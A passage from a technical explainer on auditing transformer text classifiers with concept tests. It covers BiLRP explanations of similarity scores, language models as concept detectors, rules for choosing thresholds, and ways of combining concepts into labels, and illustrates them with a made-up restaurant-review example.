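When a review scores high on "overpriced", the auditor will want to see which words produced the score. An ordinary heat map gives one number to each word of one text, but a similarity score depends on two texts. BiLRP therefore gives a number to every pair of tokens, one from each text. *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (Vasileiou and Eberle, 2024) applies BiLRP to transformers.

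The method builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which takes an output value and divides it among the units in the layer below, in proportion to their contributions. It repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the tokens. BiLRP does this separately for every coordinate m of both embeddings. If token i of the first text receives the share rₘ(i) and token j of the second receives r′ₘ(j), the value of the pair is

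R(i, j) = Σₘ rₘ(i) · r′ₘ(j)

In this made-up example, the concept "overpriced" is a single token with the embedding (0.8, 0.6), and the text "not overpriced" has the embedding (0.9, 0.2). The shares in the table are also made up.

| Token in the text | Share of coordinate 1 | Share of coordinate 2 | Value when paired with "overpriced" |
|---|---|---|---|
| overpriced | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8×0.8 + 0.6×0.5 = 0.94 |
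| not | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.8×0.1 + 0.6×(−0.3) = −0.10 |
| Total | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.84 |

The total of 0.84 is the dot product of the two embeddings. The auditor can see that the repeated word produced the score and that "not" lowered it only slightly. In a real transformer, the pair values only approximately add up to the dot product, because some constants in the network cannot be attributed to any token.

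Vasileiou and Eberle tested BiLRP on a model trained to count the nouns that two sentences share, so the correct explanation consists of the matching nouns. BiLRP's explanations had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 to the correct ones, compared with 0.67 for comparing token vectors directly.

Vasileiou and Eberle then applied the method to 1,379 sentence pairs from a similarity benchmark. In Sentence-BERT, noun-noun and noun-verb pairs were among the largest contributors to the similarity score. On biomedical texts, its high scores came mainly from matches such as "cancer" with "cancer". They note that matching works well for similar texts, but that recognising dissimilar ones may require more, such as identifying negations.

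BiLRP needs one backward pass through the network for each coordinate of each text. With 768 coordinates, a pair took about two minutes on a 12 GB graphics card, which is acceptable for a few disputed labels but too slow for every review. A concept classifier can often be explained with a single LRP pass. Because its concept vector is fixed, the dot product is a weighted sum of the review's coordinates, which LRP can trace to the review's tokens. This also works for average and difference vectors, which have no tokens of their own. Both methods explain the encoder's score, not the audited model's label.

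### Asking a language model

The main remedy is to ask a large language model whether the concept is present instead of comparing vectors. The model processes the question and the review together, so words like "not" and "ignore them" can directly affect the answer.

An early example is Text Bottleneck Models, published in 2024. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues, 2025) describes them as using GPT-4 to infer the concepts without human-labelled texts.

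Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues built the Speech Concept Bottleneck Model (SCBM) to detect hate speech and replies to it. Its concepts are more than 200 adjectives, such as "insulting" and "conciliatory", most of which social scientists helped to select. For each text and adjective, the program prompts a Llama model with the question of whether the adjective fits, then adds up the probabilities of all the ways the answer could begin with "yes". It uses this sum instead of a written answer, which could vary from run to run. A small network with about 76,000 trainable parameters then classifies the text from these sums.

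The table shows macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and gives every class equal weight.

| Dataset | SCBM | Fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa-large | Llama 3.1 asked for the class directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GermEval (offensive posts) | 0.781 | 0.786 | 0.700 |
| ELF22 (kinds of trolling) | 0.693 | 0.680 | 0.510 |
| HS-CS (hate and counter speech) | 0.581 | 0.572 | 0.270 |
| CONAN (kinds of counter speech) | 0.630 | 0.746 | 0.203 |
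| TSNH (counter speech or not) | 0.739 | 0.781 | 0.438 |

SCBM roughly matches the fine-tuned transformer on three datasets and does much worse on CONAN. The comparison with Llama in the last column gives SCBM an unfair advantage, because SCBM learned from labelled examples and Llama had none.

The method requires one query per adjective per text. GermEval's 3,532 test posts alone require more than 700,000 queries, although the program saves some computation by reusing its calculations for the part of the prompt that never changes. Accuracy levelled off at about 100 adjectives, so a shorter list would have been enough. A restaurant audit with three concepts needs only three queries per review, which is still 300,000 queries for a site with 100,000 reviews.

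Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026) avoid most of these queries in *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*. They group about 6.8 million texts into clusters, split the clusters repeatedly, and have a language model write yes-or-no questions that distinguish each cluster from the others. The second level of the hierarchy has 861 questions, the third 3,462 and the fourth 13,914. The language model answers each question for 100 sample texts. A small regression model then learns to predict the answers from an ordinary sentence embedding, so answering the questions for a new text takes one encoder run and no language model.

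On tests of similarity, clustering and search, the fourth level performs about as well as an earlier method that uses 16,419 questions, and the third level is only slightly worse. To shorten explanations, the method replaces specific questions with broader ones from a higher level, but a yes to the specific question doesn't always imply a yes to the broader one. In one example, "related to health or medical conditions" becomes a question about "physical or anatomical concepts", but an article on health insurance would fit only the first.

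The savings also mean relying on the sentence embedding again. The regression can learn to use whatever information about negation the embedding contains, which cosine similarity mostly ignores, but it cannot recover anything the encoder has lost. Oda and colleagues got their best task performance with a probability threshold of about 0.3, and warn that too low a threshold produces a "yes" where a person would say "no".

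### The detector is now a large model

A cosine score is crude, but an auditor can recompute it by hand and trace it to words. If a language model judges whether a concept is present instead, its answer comes from a network that may be larger and harder to inspect than the transformer under audit. The explanation "negative because overpriced" still looks simple, but it is difficult to check why the language model judged the text "overpriced".

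Good class predictions are little evidence that the answers about individual concepts are right. When Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues added a definition of each adjective to SCBM's prompt, the new scores correlated with the old ones at only 0.63 on GermEval and 0.59 on TSNH, but macro-F1 on GermEval barely changed, from 0.781 to 0.778. It was also 0.778 when they used a list of adjectives written by GPT-4o, which covered only about 24% of the experts' list even counting synonyms. The choice of language model also matters. With one simple classifier on ELF22, replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 raised macro-F1 from 0.36 to 0.67.

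A language model also sometimes describes the wrong speaker. In one HS-CS example, the prompt asked only about a comment, but the model's answers included "sexist", which described the message the comment replied to. In a small survey, 15 colleagues of the researchers judged 42% of the adjectives offered as explanations relevant and 28% irrelevant.

An auditor who uses a language model as a detector should therefore check its answers against human labels for each concept, using a sample that includes denials and reported opinions. Using a fixed copy of an open model also helps, because the provider of an online service can change the model during an audit.

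An auditor can combine the two approaches by using embedding scores with a low threshold to select sentences about price, which they are good at finding, and then asking the language model whether the reviewer says the place is overpriced. If one review in ten has a candidate sentence, the number of queries falls by 90%. The language model doesn't receive the complaints that the embedding missed, so the auditor should also send it a random sample of the rejected reviews.

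## How the threshold for each concept is chosen

The auditor has to choose a threshold to turn a concept score such as 0.41 into a "yes" or a "no", because encoders don't provide one. A lower threshold catches more of the reviews that complain about price but also accepts more that don't. There are several rules for choosing the threshold, and they can give different values for the same reviews.

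### Ten labelled reviews

Suppose a person reads ten reviews and notes whether each one calls the restaurant overpriced. Four do, and their concept scores are 0.62, 0.55, 0.48 and 0.41. The other six score 0.50, 0.38, 0.33, 0.30, 0.22 and 0.15. The 0.50 review contains the phrase "not overpriced at all" and scores high because cosine similarity handles negation badly. It scores higher than two of the real complaints, so no threshold classifies all ten reviews correctly.

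Recall is the share of complaints that pass the test, and the false-alarm rate is the share of other reviews that pass. Precision is the share of passing reviews that are complaints. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), which is high only when both are high.

| Threshold | Complaints passing (of 4) | Others passing (of 6) | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
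| 0.40 | 4 | 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 0.45 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.52 | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

Complaints make up 40% of this sample. Suppose they make up only 5% of new reviews, and the threshold of 0.40 keeps the same error rates. Out of 1,000 new reviews, all 50 complaints pass the threshold, and so do about 158 of the other 950 (one in six). Precision falls to 50/208, or about 0.24, so about three out of four "yes" answers are wrong.

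The auditor would also report that 21% of reviews complain about price when only 5% do. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Level Risk and Calibration for Governance in Diffusion Foundation Models*, give the relation between the two shares. With a false-alarm rate a and a miss rate m,

measured share = (1 − a − m) × true share + a

Here a is 1/6 and m is 0, so a true share of 0.05 gives 0.208. An auditor who knows both error rates can solve the equation for the true share, provided the rates still hold for the new reviews.

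### Rules that use labels

The most common rule is maximum F1:

1. Sort the labelled reviews by score.
2. Compute F1 for a threshold between each pair of neighbouring scores.
3. Keep the threshold with the highest F1. If a range of thresholds ties, take the middle.

In the example, every threshold above 0.38 and up to 0.41 gives an F1 of 0.89, so 0.40 is as good as any. The rule needs reviews with and without the concept, and it guarantees only that no other threshold has a higher F1 on those reviews. The F1 score can make the test look better than it is, because answering "yes" to all ten reviews gives 0.57.

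The best threshold also depends on how common the concept is in the labelled sample. If complaints make up 5% of reviews and the error rates stay the same, F1 drops to 0.39 at a threshold of 0.40 but stays at 0.67 at a threshold of 0.52, so maximising F1 would now give 0.52. Auditors often add complaints to a labelled sample because random samples contain so few. If they then maximise F1 without correcting for this, the threshold will probably be too low for ordinary reviews.

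A fixed false-alarm rate avoids this dependence. The auditor takes labelled reviews that lack the concept, sorts them by score, and picks the lowest threshold that lets through no more than, for example, 5% of them. With six such reviews, a single false alarm is 17%, so the threshold must exclude all six, which puts it above 0.50, for example at 0.52. The rule needs no labelled complaints, but without them the auditor can't tell that this threshold misses half of the complaints. A low false-alarm rate also doesn't ensure high precision. At 5% false alarms and perfect recall, the classifier for a concept found in 5% of reviews has a precision of only 0.51.

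In cost weighting, the auditor assigns one penalty to a false alarm and another to a miss, then chooses the candidate threshold with the lowest total penalty. The threshold of 0.40 gives one false alarm and 0.52 gives two misses, so 0.52 is better only if the penalty for a false alarm is more than twice that for a miss. For new reviews, the auditor also has to weight the errors by how often they will occur. With 5% complaints, the expected errors per review are 0.95 × 1/6 = 0.158 false alarms at 0.40 and 0.05 × 1/2 = 0.025 misses at 0.52. The lower threshold is then better only if the penalty for a miss is more than about six times that for a false alarm. The method needs both positive and negative labels and an estimate of how common the concept is. It minimizes the total penalty on the sample but sets no limit on either kind of error.

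If the auditor knows the probability p that a review contains the concept, the calculation is even simpler. A "yes" has an expected cost of (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm), and a "no" has an expected cost of p × (cost of a miss). "Yes" is therefore the cheaper answer when p is at least

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

A cosine score of 0.62 doesn't mean a 62% probability. Xu and colleagues measured the error of treating cosine scores as probabilities. Across six groups of images, the average gap between the supposed probability and the actual frequency ranged from 9 to 18 percentage points. They reduced the gap to between 4 and 8 points with isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from scores to probabilities. They fitted these functions on 2,688 labelled image-concept pairs, far more than most auditors will label for a single concept.

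### Does the choice of rule matter?

Xu and colleagues also compared maximum F1 with a 5% false-alarm rule. They studied image generators, which a user can control with a written prompt or with a learned embedding, a vector trained to represent a particular concept. They generated images both ways and used a separate model's cosine score to test whether each image showed the concept. They then measured the gap, which is how much more often the concept appeared with learned embeddings than with prompts.

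Under maximum F1, the gaps in three settings were 0.25, 0.22 and 0.23. Under the 5% rule they were 0.24, 0.22 and 0.23.

This is mildly reassuring for an auditor who wants to compare two groups of texts, although a result about generated images may not carry over to reviews. It doesn't show that the rates themselves are stable. In a made-up example, a change of rule could lower the two rates from 0.30 and 0.55 to 0.10 and 0.34, while the gap would only shrink from 0.25 to 0.24. The ablation doesn't report the rates under the 5% rule. Xu and colleagues also had only about 42 labelled images per concept for fitting thresholds, so 5% of the images without a concept is at most two images.

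### Rules that need no labels

With a quantile rule, the auditor decides what share of reviews should pass and sets the threshold accordingly. If the top 40% of the ten reviews pass, the threshold lies between 0.41 and 0.48. Even though 40% is the correct share, the test accepts the denial at 0.50 and misses the complaint at 0.41, because the rule controls only how many reviews pass. If the auditor applied it separately to each month's reviews, it would give the same share of complaints every month, even if the restaurants doubled their prices.

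For a yes-or-no test, the Jenks natural breaks method tries every split of the sorted scores into a low group and a high group, and keeps the one with the smallest total squared distance between each score and its group's mean. ClassifSAE, a method for finding concepts inside text classifiers, uses this method.

On the ten reviews, the best split falls between 0.38 and 0.41, which is also where maximizing F1 with labels put the threshold. Its total squared distance is 0.0580, only slightly less than the 0.0590 for the split just below it and the 0.0600 for the one just above.

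The Jenks method finds a split even when none of the reviews contain the concept. Without the four complaints, the best split of the remaining six scores is between 0.22 and 0.30, and the test would wrongly label four reviews as overpriced. The method makes most sense when a histogram of the scores has two clear humps. A concept found in 5% of reviews is unlikely to produce a visible second hump.

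A plateau search replaces labels with a separate automatic check. Talukder, Alam and Azim (2026), in *An Approach for Embedding-Guided Function Reuse Detection in Embedded C Software*, use it to find functions that one device's software could borrow from another's. Similarity alone is not enough for this, since two functions can score 0.96 and still need different hardware. For every pair of functions, a program therefore applies rule-based checks, for instance whether both take the same number of inputs. The search then works as follows:

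1. Try 200 evenly spaced thresholds between the lowest and the highest score.
2. At each threshold, count the pairs that reach it and also pass the checks.
3. Take the highest threshold at which the count is still at its maximum.

Raising the threshold can only remove pairs, so the count can never rise, although Talukder and colleagues describe it as first rising, then staying level and finally falling. The procedure therefore amounts to setting the threshold at or just below the score of the lowest-scoring pair that passes the checks. The checks don't depend on the encoder, so under the definition the maximum count should be the same for all eight encoders, but the published maximums range from 8 to 23.

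In a restaurant audit, the check might be a list of phrases such as "rip-off" and "too expensive". If only the four complaints matched the list, the threshold would be 0.41. If a review scoring 0.22 also matched because it said "too expensive for my sister, so we went without her", the threshold would drop to 0.22 and nine of the ten reviews would pass. The threshold is set so that every text that passes the check also passes the concept test, so one false match can make it much too low.

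### Rules with a guarantee

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee about the next review, while the rules so far describe only the reviews the auditor already has. The guarantee requires exchangeability, which *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) explains as old and new data having the same distribution and their order not mattering. The paper uses conformal prediction to set thresholds for a robot's concept tests, which compare the embedding of the current camera image with embeddings of target images.

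This argument depends only on how the scores rank. Suppose a new complaint about price is exchangeable with the four labelled ones. Then each of the five is equally likely to have the lowest score, so the new one has a one-in-five chance of scoring lowest. A threshold of 0.41, the lowest of the four labelled scores, therefore catches a new complaint with probability at least 80%.

If the auditor has n labelled complaints and tolerates a miss rate α, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down. For a miss rate of 5%, k is zero when there are fewer than 19 labelled complaints, and only a test that accepts everything meets the guarantee.

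The same reasoning works for false alarms, using the six labelled reviews without the concept. Their highest score is 0.50, so a threshold just above that has at most a 1/7 chance, or about 14%, of accepting a new review without the concept. The auditor saw no false alarms at this threshold, but six reviews are too few to guarantee a lower probability.

These probabilities are averages over all the samples the auditor might have drawn. A particular sample may be unlucky and produce a threshold with a higher error rate. Learn then Test makes a promise that accounts for this. For false alarms, it works like this:

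1. Set a limit, such as a 5% false-alarm rate, and a confidence level, such as 95%.
2. List the candidate thresholds before looking at the labelled reviews.
3. For each candidate, count the false alarms. Compute how likely a count that low or lower would be if the true rate were exactly 5%.
4. Keep the candidates for which this probability is below 5%, using a stricter cut-off if there are several candidates.
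5. Choose among the survivors, for example the lowest threshold, which misses the fewest complaints.

With no false alarms in n reviews, the probability in step 3 is 0.95ⁿ. This first falls below 5% at n = 59, so an auditor needs at least 59 labelled reviews without the concept, even if none of them passes the threshold. With the six in the example, the probability is 0.74, so no threshold is accepted. Six reviews could only support a false-alarm limit of about 39%.

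Either method can still give a poor test. A threshold can meet a limit on false alarms and still miss nearly every complaint, so the auditor should report recall next to the guarantee. Both guarantees also apply only to agreement with the human labels. If the person who labelled the reviews counted "a bit pricey" as overpriced on some days and not on others, the guarantee is for agreement with those inconsistent labels.

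### Why one cut-off cannot serve every encoder

Contrastive training doesn't determine the overall level of the similarity scores, because adding 0.3 to every similarity in the loss formula would leave the result unchanged. Two encoders can therefore rank reviews equally well but differ greatly in the scores they give unrelated reviews.

The code-matching cut-offs of Talukder and colleagues are 0.528 for MPNet, 0.706 for BGE-small and 0.915 for E5-small. The exact values deserve little trust because of the problems with their procedure. The difference in scale is more believable, since they also report that most distinct pairs score near 0.85 with E5-small and cite a benchmark in which score distributions differ by up to 0.3 between encoders. An auditor who used BGE-small's cut-off with E5-small would accept most of those distinct pairs. Using E5-small's cut-off with BGE-small, whose highest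 score was 0.94, would mean rejecting nearly everything.

A high cut-off isn't necessarily strict, because wrong matches can also score high. In *Context Selection for Hypothesis and Statistical Evidence Extraction from Full-Text Scientific Articles*, Koneru, Wu and Rajtmajer (2026) used language models to extract hypotheses from papers. To decide which extractions matched the hypotheses experts had marked, they rated a sample by hand, compared the texts using Gemini embeddings, and tried every cut-off from 0.10 to 1.00 in steps of 0.01. The best cut-off, 0.89, had an F1 of only 0.72. One wrong extraction, which mentioned the same "covert influence" as the expert's hypothesis but got the cause wrong, scored 0.875, just below that cut-off.

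Even within a single encoder, each concept needs its own threshold. Nearly every restaurant review mentions food, so a review with no praise for the food may still score 0.35 on "good food", while a review that never mentions money may score only 0.15 on "overpriced". Xu and colleagues fitted a separate threshold for each of their 64 concepts. If labels are too scarce for that, an auditor can take each concept's scores, subtract their average over unlabelled reviews and divide by their standard deviation. This puts the concepts on a similar scale, but the auditor must still decide how far above average a score has to be to count as a "yes".

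The right threshold also depends on the length of the text being scored. Scoring a review sentence by sentence and keeping the highest score usually gives a higher number than embedding the whole review, so the auditor has to fit the threshold on scores computed the same way as those it will be applied to. Koneru and colleagues seem not to have done this, because they rated whole extractions but applied the 0.89 cut-off to single sentences.

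### Testing on reviews that did not set the threshold

The F1 of 0.89 in the example is too optimistic, because the auditor chose 0.40 by looking at the same ten reviews. Leave-one-out testing corrects for this by setting one review aside, fitting the threshold on the other nine, testing it on the held-out review, and repeating this for all ten.

Most answers stay the same, but two become wrong. Without the complaint at 0.41, the best range is 0.38 to 0.48 and its midpoint is 0.43, so the test misses that complaint. Without the review at 0.38, the midpoint drops to 0.37 and that review becomes a false alarm. The denial at 0.50 is still a false alarm. With three complaints found, one missed and two false alarms, the F1 is 0.67 instead of 0.89.

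Koneru and colleagues also calculated their reported 0.72 on the same set they used to choose their cut-off. They tried only 91 cut-offs on one measure, so 0.72 may be only slightly too high, but a separate test set would have shown by how much. Xu and colleagues used 70% of their labelled images to fit thresholds and probabilities and the other 30% to check the probabilities. An auditor with a few hundred labelled reviews can split them in the same way, but repeated splits waste fewer labels when there are only a few dozen.

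Separate data removes the bias, but the estimates are still uncertain because the sample is small. One false alarm in six reviews is a rate of 17%, and its 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion from a small sample, runs from 3% to 56%. If complaints make up 5% of new reviews and all of them pass the 0.40 threshold, precision could be from 0.09 to 0.64. The perfect recall is also uncertain, since four out of four is compatible with a true recall of 51%.

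More labels help, but finding enough examples of a rare concept means labelling many reviews. If 5% of reviews are complaints, a random sample needs about 1,000 reviews to contain 50 of them. Labelling mainly high-scoring reviews finds complaints faster, but it overstates recall because low-scoring complaints are mostly left out of the sample. To correct for this, an auditor can label a larger share of the high-scoring reviews and a smaller random share of the rest, then weight each labelled review by the number of reviews it represents.

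### When the reviews change

A threshold can become outdated even if the classifier doesn't change. Suppose the booking site expands from city restaurants to beach resorts, where reviewers complain about "resort fees" and "tourist prices". The encoder may score these complaints lower than the ones the auditor labelled, and a threshold fitted on city reviews would then miss more of them.

A statistical guarantee doesn't protect against this, because the new reviews are no longer exchangeable with the old ones. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with images in *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection of wrong-object boxes*. They built a score to flag wrong boxes from models that draw a box around an object described in words. They set a threshold with a risk guarantee and an 8% target, using labels from one image collection, RefCOCO. The guarantee failed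 for two of the models on another collection, Objects365. They conclude that the labels have to come from the domain where the threshold will be used.

Auditors can watch for change without labels by comparing the distribution of concept scores from month to month. But if the share of "yes" answers rises from 21% to 30%, they need fresh labels to determine whether restaurants have become more expensive or the test has become worse. A new version of the encoder may produce scores on a different scale, so auditors have to fit every threshold again.

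### Leaving close cases open

The test gives the same "yes" to a review at 0.41 as to one at 0.62, although the first is far less certain. An auditor can instead use two thresholds and leave the reviews between them undecided. In the example, the test could return "yes" at 0.51 or above, "no" below 0.39, and no answer in between. It would then classify seven of the ten reviews correctly, and a person would have to read the other three, at 0.50, 0.48 and 0.41. I chose these thresholds after seeing the labels, so the test would make some errors on new reviews.

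*Classification with Conceptual Safeguards* (Joren, Marx and Ustun, 2024) develops this idea for concept bottleneck models. Its method carries the uncertainty about each concept through to the label and abstains when the label is too uncertain. The review in the first example describes good food and slow service, and has an "overpriced" score of 0.41. The probability of a positive label is 0.38 if "overpriced" applies and 0.73 if it doesn't. If there is a 60% chance that it applies, the overall probability is 0.6 × 0.38 + 0.4 × 0.73 = 0.52. This is close to 0.5, so the classifier should abstain. With a single threshold of 0.40, it would have treated the review as overpriced and reported 0.38, hiding this uncertainty.

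The method also picks out concepts for a person to confirm, starting with those most likely to resolve the abstention, and the auditor can limit the number of checks. Here, checking "overpriced" would settle the label whether or not the concept is present. Concepts that can't change the label don't need to be checked. In tests on datasets with concept labels, Joren and colleagues found that these safeguards can improve both accuracy and the share of cases the model decides.

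An earlier design, *Learn to explain yourself, when you can* (2022), instead skips the concepts when the model's confidence in them is low and predicts the label directly, so the user gets a label without a concept-based reason. That may suit a product that always needs an answer, but it is little use to a restaurant owner who wants to know the reason.

Abstaining can bias an audit of many reviews because the undecided reviews aren't a random selection. They include many denials, mixed opinions and mild complaints. If the auditor drops them, the statistics describe only the clear-cut reviews. It is better to have a person decide a random sample of the undecided reviews and to weight those answers so that they represent all the undecided ones.

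### How a threshold can create or remove a reliance

Suppose the auditor wants to know whether the transformer labels reviews negative more often when they call a restaurant overpriced. Of the ten reviews, the transformer labelled five negative, those at 0.55, 0.50, 0.48, 0.41 and 0.30. The auditor runs the concept test and compares the share of negative labels among the "yes" reviews with the share among the "no" reviews.

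| Threshold | Negative among "yes" | Negative among "no" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 4 of 6 (67%) | 1 of 4 (25%) | +42 points |
| 0.40 | 4 of 5 (80%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | +60 points |
| 0.45 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 2 of 6 (33%) | +42 points |
| 0.52 | 1 of 2 (50%) | 4 of 8 (50%) | 0 points |
| 0.60 | 0 of 1 (0%) | 5 of 9 (56%) | −56 points |
| (human labels) | 3 of 4 (75%) | 2 of 6 (33%) | +42 points |

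At a threshold of 0.40, complaints about price seem to make a favourable label from the transformer much less likely. At 0.52 they seem to have no effect, and at 0.60 they seem to make a favourable label more likely. The transformer's labels are the same at every threshold. Both 0.40 and 0.52 are defensible choices, since the first maximises F1 and the second keeps false alarms below 5%.

Ten reviews exaggerate the swings, but a larger sample doesn't remove the problem. If the test's errors are unrelated to the transformer's labels, then

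measured difference = (precision − share of complaints among the "no" reviews) × true difference

Suppose the true difference is 42 points and 5% of a large set of reviews complain about price. At a threshold of 0.40, precision is 0.24 and none of the "no" reviews are complaints, so the measured difference is only about 10 points. At 0.52, precision is 1 and about 2.6% of the "no" reviews are complaints, so the measured difference is about 41 points. The stricter threshold hid the difference in the small sample but recovers nearly all of it here, because false alarms reduce the measured difference far more when the concept is rare.

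The errors may also be related to the labels, in which case the test can show a difference where none exists. If the transformer reacts to the word "overpriced" even in a denial, as it may have done with the review at 0.50, the denials that pass the test will tend to have negative labels. The auditor would then mistake the transformer's reliance on that word for reliance on complaints about price.

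An auditor who tries many thresholds and reports the most striking result can find support for almost any conclusion. With three concepts and 20 candidate thresholds for each, there are 8,000 combinations. The best protection is to choose the rule for setting thresholds and fit them on human labels before looking at the transformer's decisions. The auditor should then report the difference over a range of plausible thresholds. If it changes sign within that range, the concept test can't support a claim about reliance in either direction.

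## How concept tests are combined into a class decision

After the auditor sets the thresholds, the concept tests reduce each review to a short list of yes and no answers, and a combining rule turns that list into a label. Most classifiers use a weighted sum, logical rules or a decision tree. These methods can match on every label and still give a restaurant owner different reasons for it.

### A weighted sum

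Suppose the classifier adds +1.5 for "good food", −1.2 for "overpriced" and −0.8 for "slow service", with no constant term. The review of the superb but late and expensive lamb passes all three tests. Its total is 1.5 − 1.2 − 0.8 = −0.5, so the label is negative. If the review failed the "overpriced" test, the total would be +0.7 and the label would be positive.

Removing "slow service" instead also makes the total positive, at +0.3, so neither complaint would have produced the negative label without the other. The owner may miss this and conclude that the price alone caused the label.

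A person can easily read three weights but not 248. A sparse linear layer is a weighted sum in which most weights are exactly zero. To get one, the builder adds a training penalty proportional to the absolute size of the weights. Shrinking a weight reduces this penalty at the same rate however small the weight already is, so training sets a concept's weight to zero if the concept doesn't improve the predictions enough to offset the penalty. A penalty on squared weights is almost zero for small weights, so it leaves many of them in place.

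A zero weight doesn't prove that the property is irrelevant, though. If the list contains both "overpriced" and "too expensive", training may keep one and drop the other.

### Rules and trees that give the same labels

With three tests there are only eight possible lists of answers. The table counts a total of exactly zero as negative.

| Good food | Overpriced | Slow service | Total | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
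| yes | no | no | +1.5 | positive |
| yes | no | yes | +0.7 | positive |
| yes | yes | no | +0.3 | positive |
| yes | yes | yes | −0.5 | negative |
| no | no | no | 0 | negative |
| no | no | yes | −0.8 | negative |
| no | yes | no | −1.2 | negative |
| no | yes | yes | −2.0 | negative |

One logical rule produces the same eight labels: a review is positive if it has good food and is not both overpriced and slow. The weights used for the lamb review in the first section (+2.0, −1.5 and −1.0) also produce them, so the labels alone don't determine the weights. Fitted weights also reflect how often each combination is positive in the training data, and a rule omits this information. The rule labels totals of −0.5 and −2.0 as equally "negative", although the review with −0.5 was much closer to being positive.

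A decision tree applies one test at a time, and each answer determines which test comes next. This tree also matches the table:

1. Test for "good food". If the answer is no, the label is negative.
2. Otherwise, test for "overpriced". If the answer is no, the label is positive.
3. Otherwise, test for "slow service". The label is negative if the answer is yes and positive if it is no.

The order of the tests affects the explanation. For example, a review in the last row of the table has no praise for the food and complains about both price and service. The tree above stops after the first test, so its explanation is the lack of good food. Another tree could test "overpriced" first, then "slow service", and stop there, so its explanation would be the two complaints. The two trees can agree on all eight labels, so an auditor shouldn't assume that the first test is the most important.

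The methods differ more when the meaning of one concept depends on another. Suppose the booking site also lists bars, and its reviewers like quiet restaurants and lively bars. Let b be the constant, q the weight for "quiet" and r the weight for "bar". A quiet restaurant and a lively bar should both be positive, so b + q and b + r must both be above zero, and so must their sum, 2b + q + r. A noisy restaurant and a quiet bar should both be negative, so b and b + q + r can't be above zero, and neither can their sum, which is also 2b + q + r. Therefore no weights classify all four cases correctly. A tree handles this case with two levels of tests.

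Trees do badly when the label depends on a count. Suppose there are eleven tests for different complaints, and a review is negative if at least six apply. A linear layer needs only eleven equal weights and a constant. A tree must check at least six answers before it can assign a label, so it needs at least 2⁶ = 64 endpoints. Gan, Poggio and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Power of Decision Trees in Auto-Regressive Language Modeling* that a tree needs even more endpoints, 2ⁿ for n tests, to decide whether the number of yes answers is odd or even, because changing any single answer changes the result.

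### What yes-or-no answers lose and scores obscure

Two reviews each score 0.52 on "good food" and 0.47 on "slow service", but on "overpriced" the first scores 0.36 and the second 0.34. With the thresholds from the first section (0.40, 0.38 and 0.35), only the first review counts as overpriced. Its total is −0.5 and the second's is +0.7, so a difference of 0.02 in one score gives them opposite labels.

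The classifier could instead multiply each weight by the score itself. With the same weights, the two totals are −0.028 and −0.004, both negative and almost equal. Among reviews that pass the "overpriced" test, a score of 0.62 then counts for more than one of 0.36, though the higher score may reflect clearer wording or a shorter review rather than a harsher complaint.

The drawback is that nearly every concept now contributes to every label. A review can score 0.35 on "good food" without praising the food. That score contributes 1.5 × 0.35 = +0.53, slightly more in size than the −0.49 from the lamb review's complaint about price, so the explanation would list "good food" as a reason for the label. Subtracting each concept's average score over many reviews reduces this problem.

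Weights on scores are also hard to compare. If "slow service" scores vary only from 0.30 to 0.40, a weight of −5 can change the total by at most 0.5. If "overpriced" scores vary from 0.10 to 0.60, a weight of −1 can change it by just as much. An auditor should therefore multiply each weight by the spread of its scores before comparing weights. Small differences in scores can also carry class information that has little to do with the concept's name.

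### How CB-LLM gets from concepts to a label

The Concept Bottleneck Large Language Model (CB-LLM) is a full-scale example of a sparse linear layer on continuous scores. Sun and colleagues build it in five steps.

**1. Generate the concepts.** They prompt ChatGPT once per class for typical features of that class, giving it four hand-written examples. Each concept therefore belongs to a class. In the restaurant example, "good food" would belong to positive reviews and "overpriced" to negative ones.

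**2. Scoring the texts.** Each text's score is the dot product of its sentence embedding and the concept's. The encoder is all-mpnet-base-v2, which did no better than chance on Cao's hardest negation test.

**3. Correct the scores.** A score is kept only if it is above zero and the concept belongs to the text's true class. All other scores become zero. If the lamb review has a negative label, its scores for good food, price and service change from (0.52, 0.41, 0.47) to (0, 0.41, 0.47). The correction therefore makes the concept scores depend on the class label: the training target for good food is zero even though the reviewer called the lamb superb.

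**4. Train the concept layer.** A pretrained transformer such as RoBERTa turns the text into a vector, and a new layer converts this vector into one number per concept. Training adjusts both the transformer and the new layer to make these numbers resemble the corrected scores. A variant of cosine similarity measures the resemblance, cubing the values first, which gives large scores more influence.

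**5. Train the final layer.** Any negative output of the concept layer becomes zero. A linear layer then computes the class from the remaining values, using the training loss

prediction error + λ [α Σ|w| + (1 − α) ½ Σw²]

with λ = 0.0007 and α = 0.99. Nearly all of the penalty is therefore on absolute weights, which makes the layer sparse.

CB-LLM learns from continuous scores instead of applying yes-or-no concept tests like those described so far. Its only threshold is zero, so outputs of 0.02 and 0.90 both reach the final layer, each in proportion to its size. Sun and colleagues remove negative outputs because a negative value is ambiguous in the same way as a "no" in a concept test.

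To explain a label, they multiply each concept's output by its weight for the predicted class and list the concepts with the largest products. The arithmetic is as easy to follow as in the restaurant example, although the concept outputs still come from an opaque transformer.

### What the CB-LLM results measure

The tests cover film reviews (SST2), Yelp reviews, news in four categories (AG News) and encyclopedia entries in 14 categories (DBpedia). The table gives the share of test texts that each model classified correctly.

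| Model | SST2 | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-LLM without correction | 90.1% | 93.1% | 90.1% | 98.3% |
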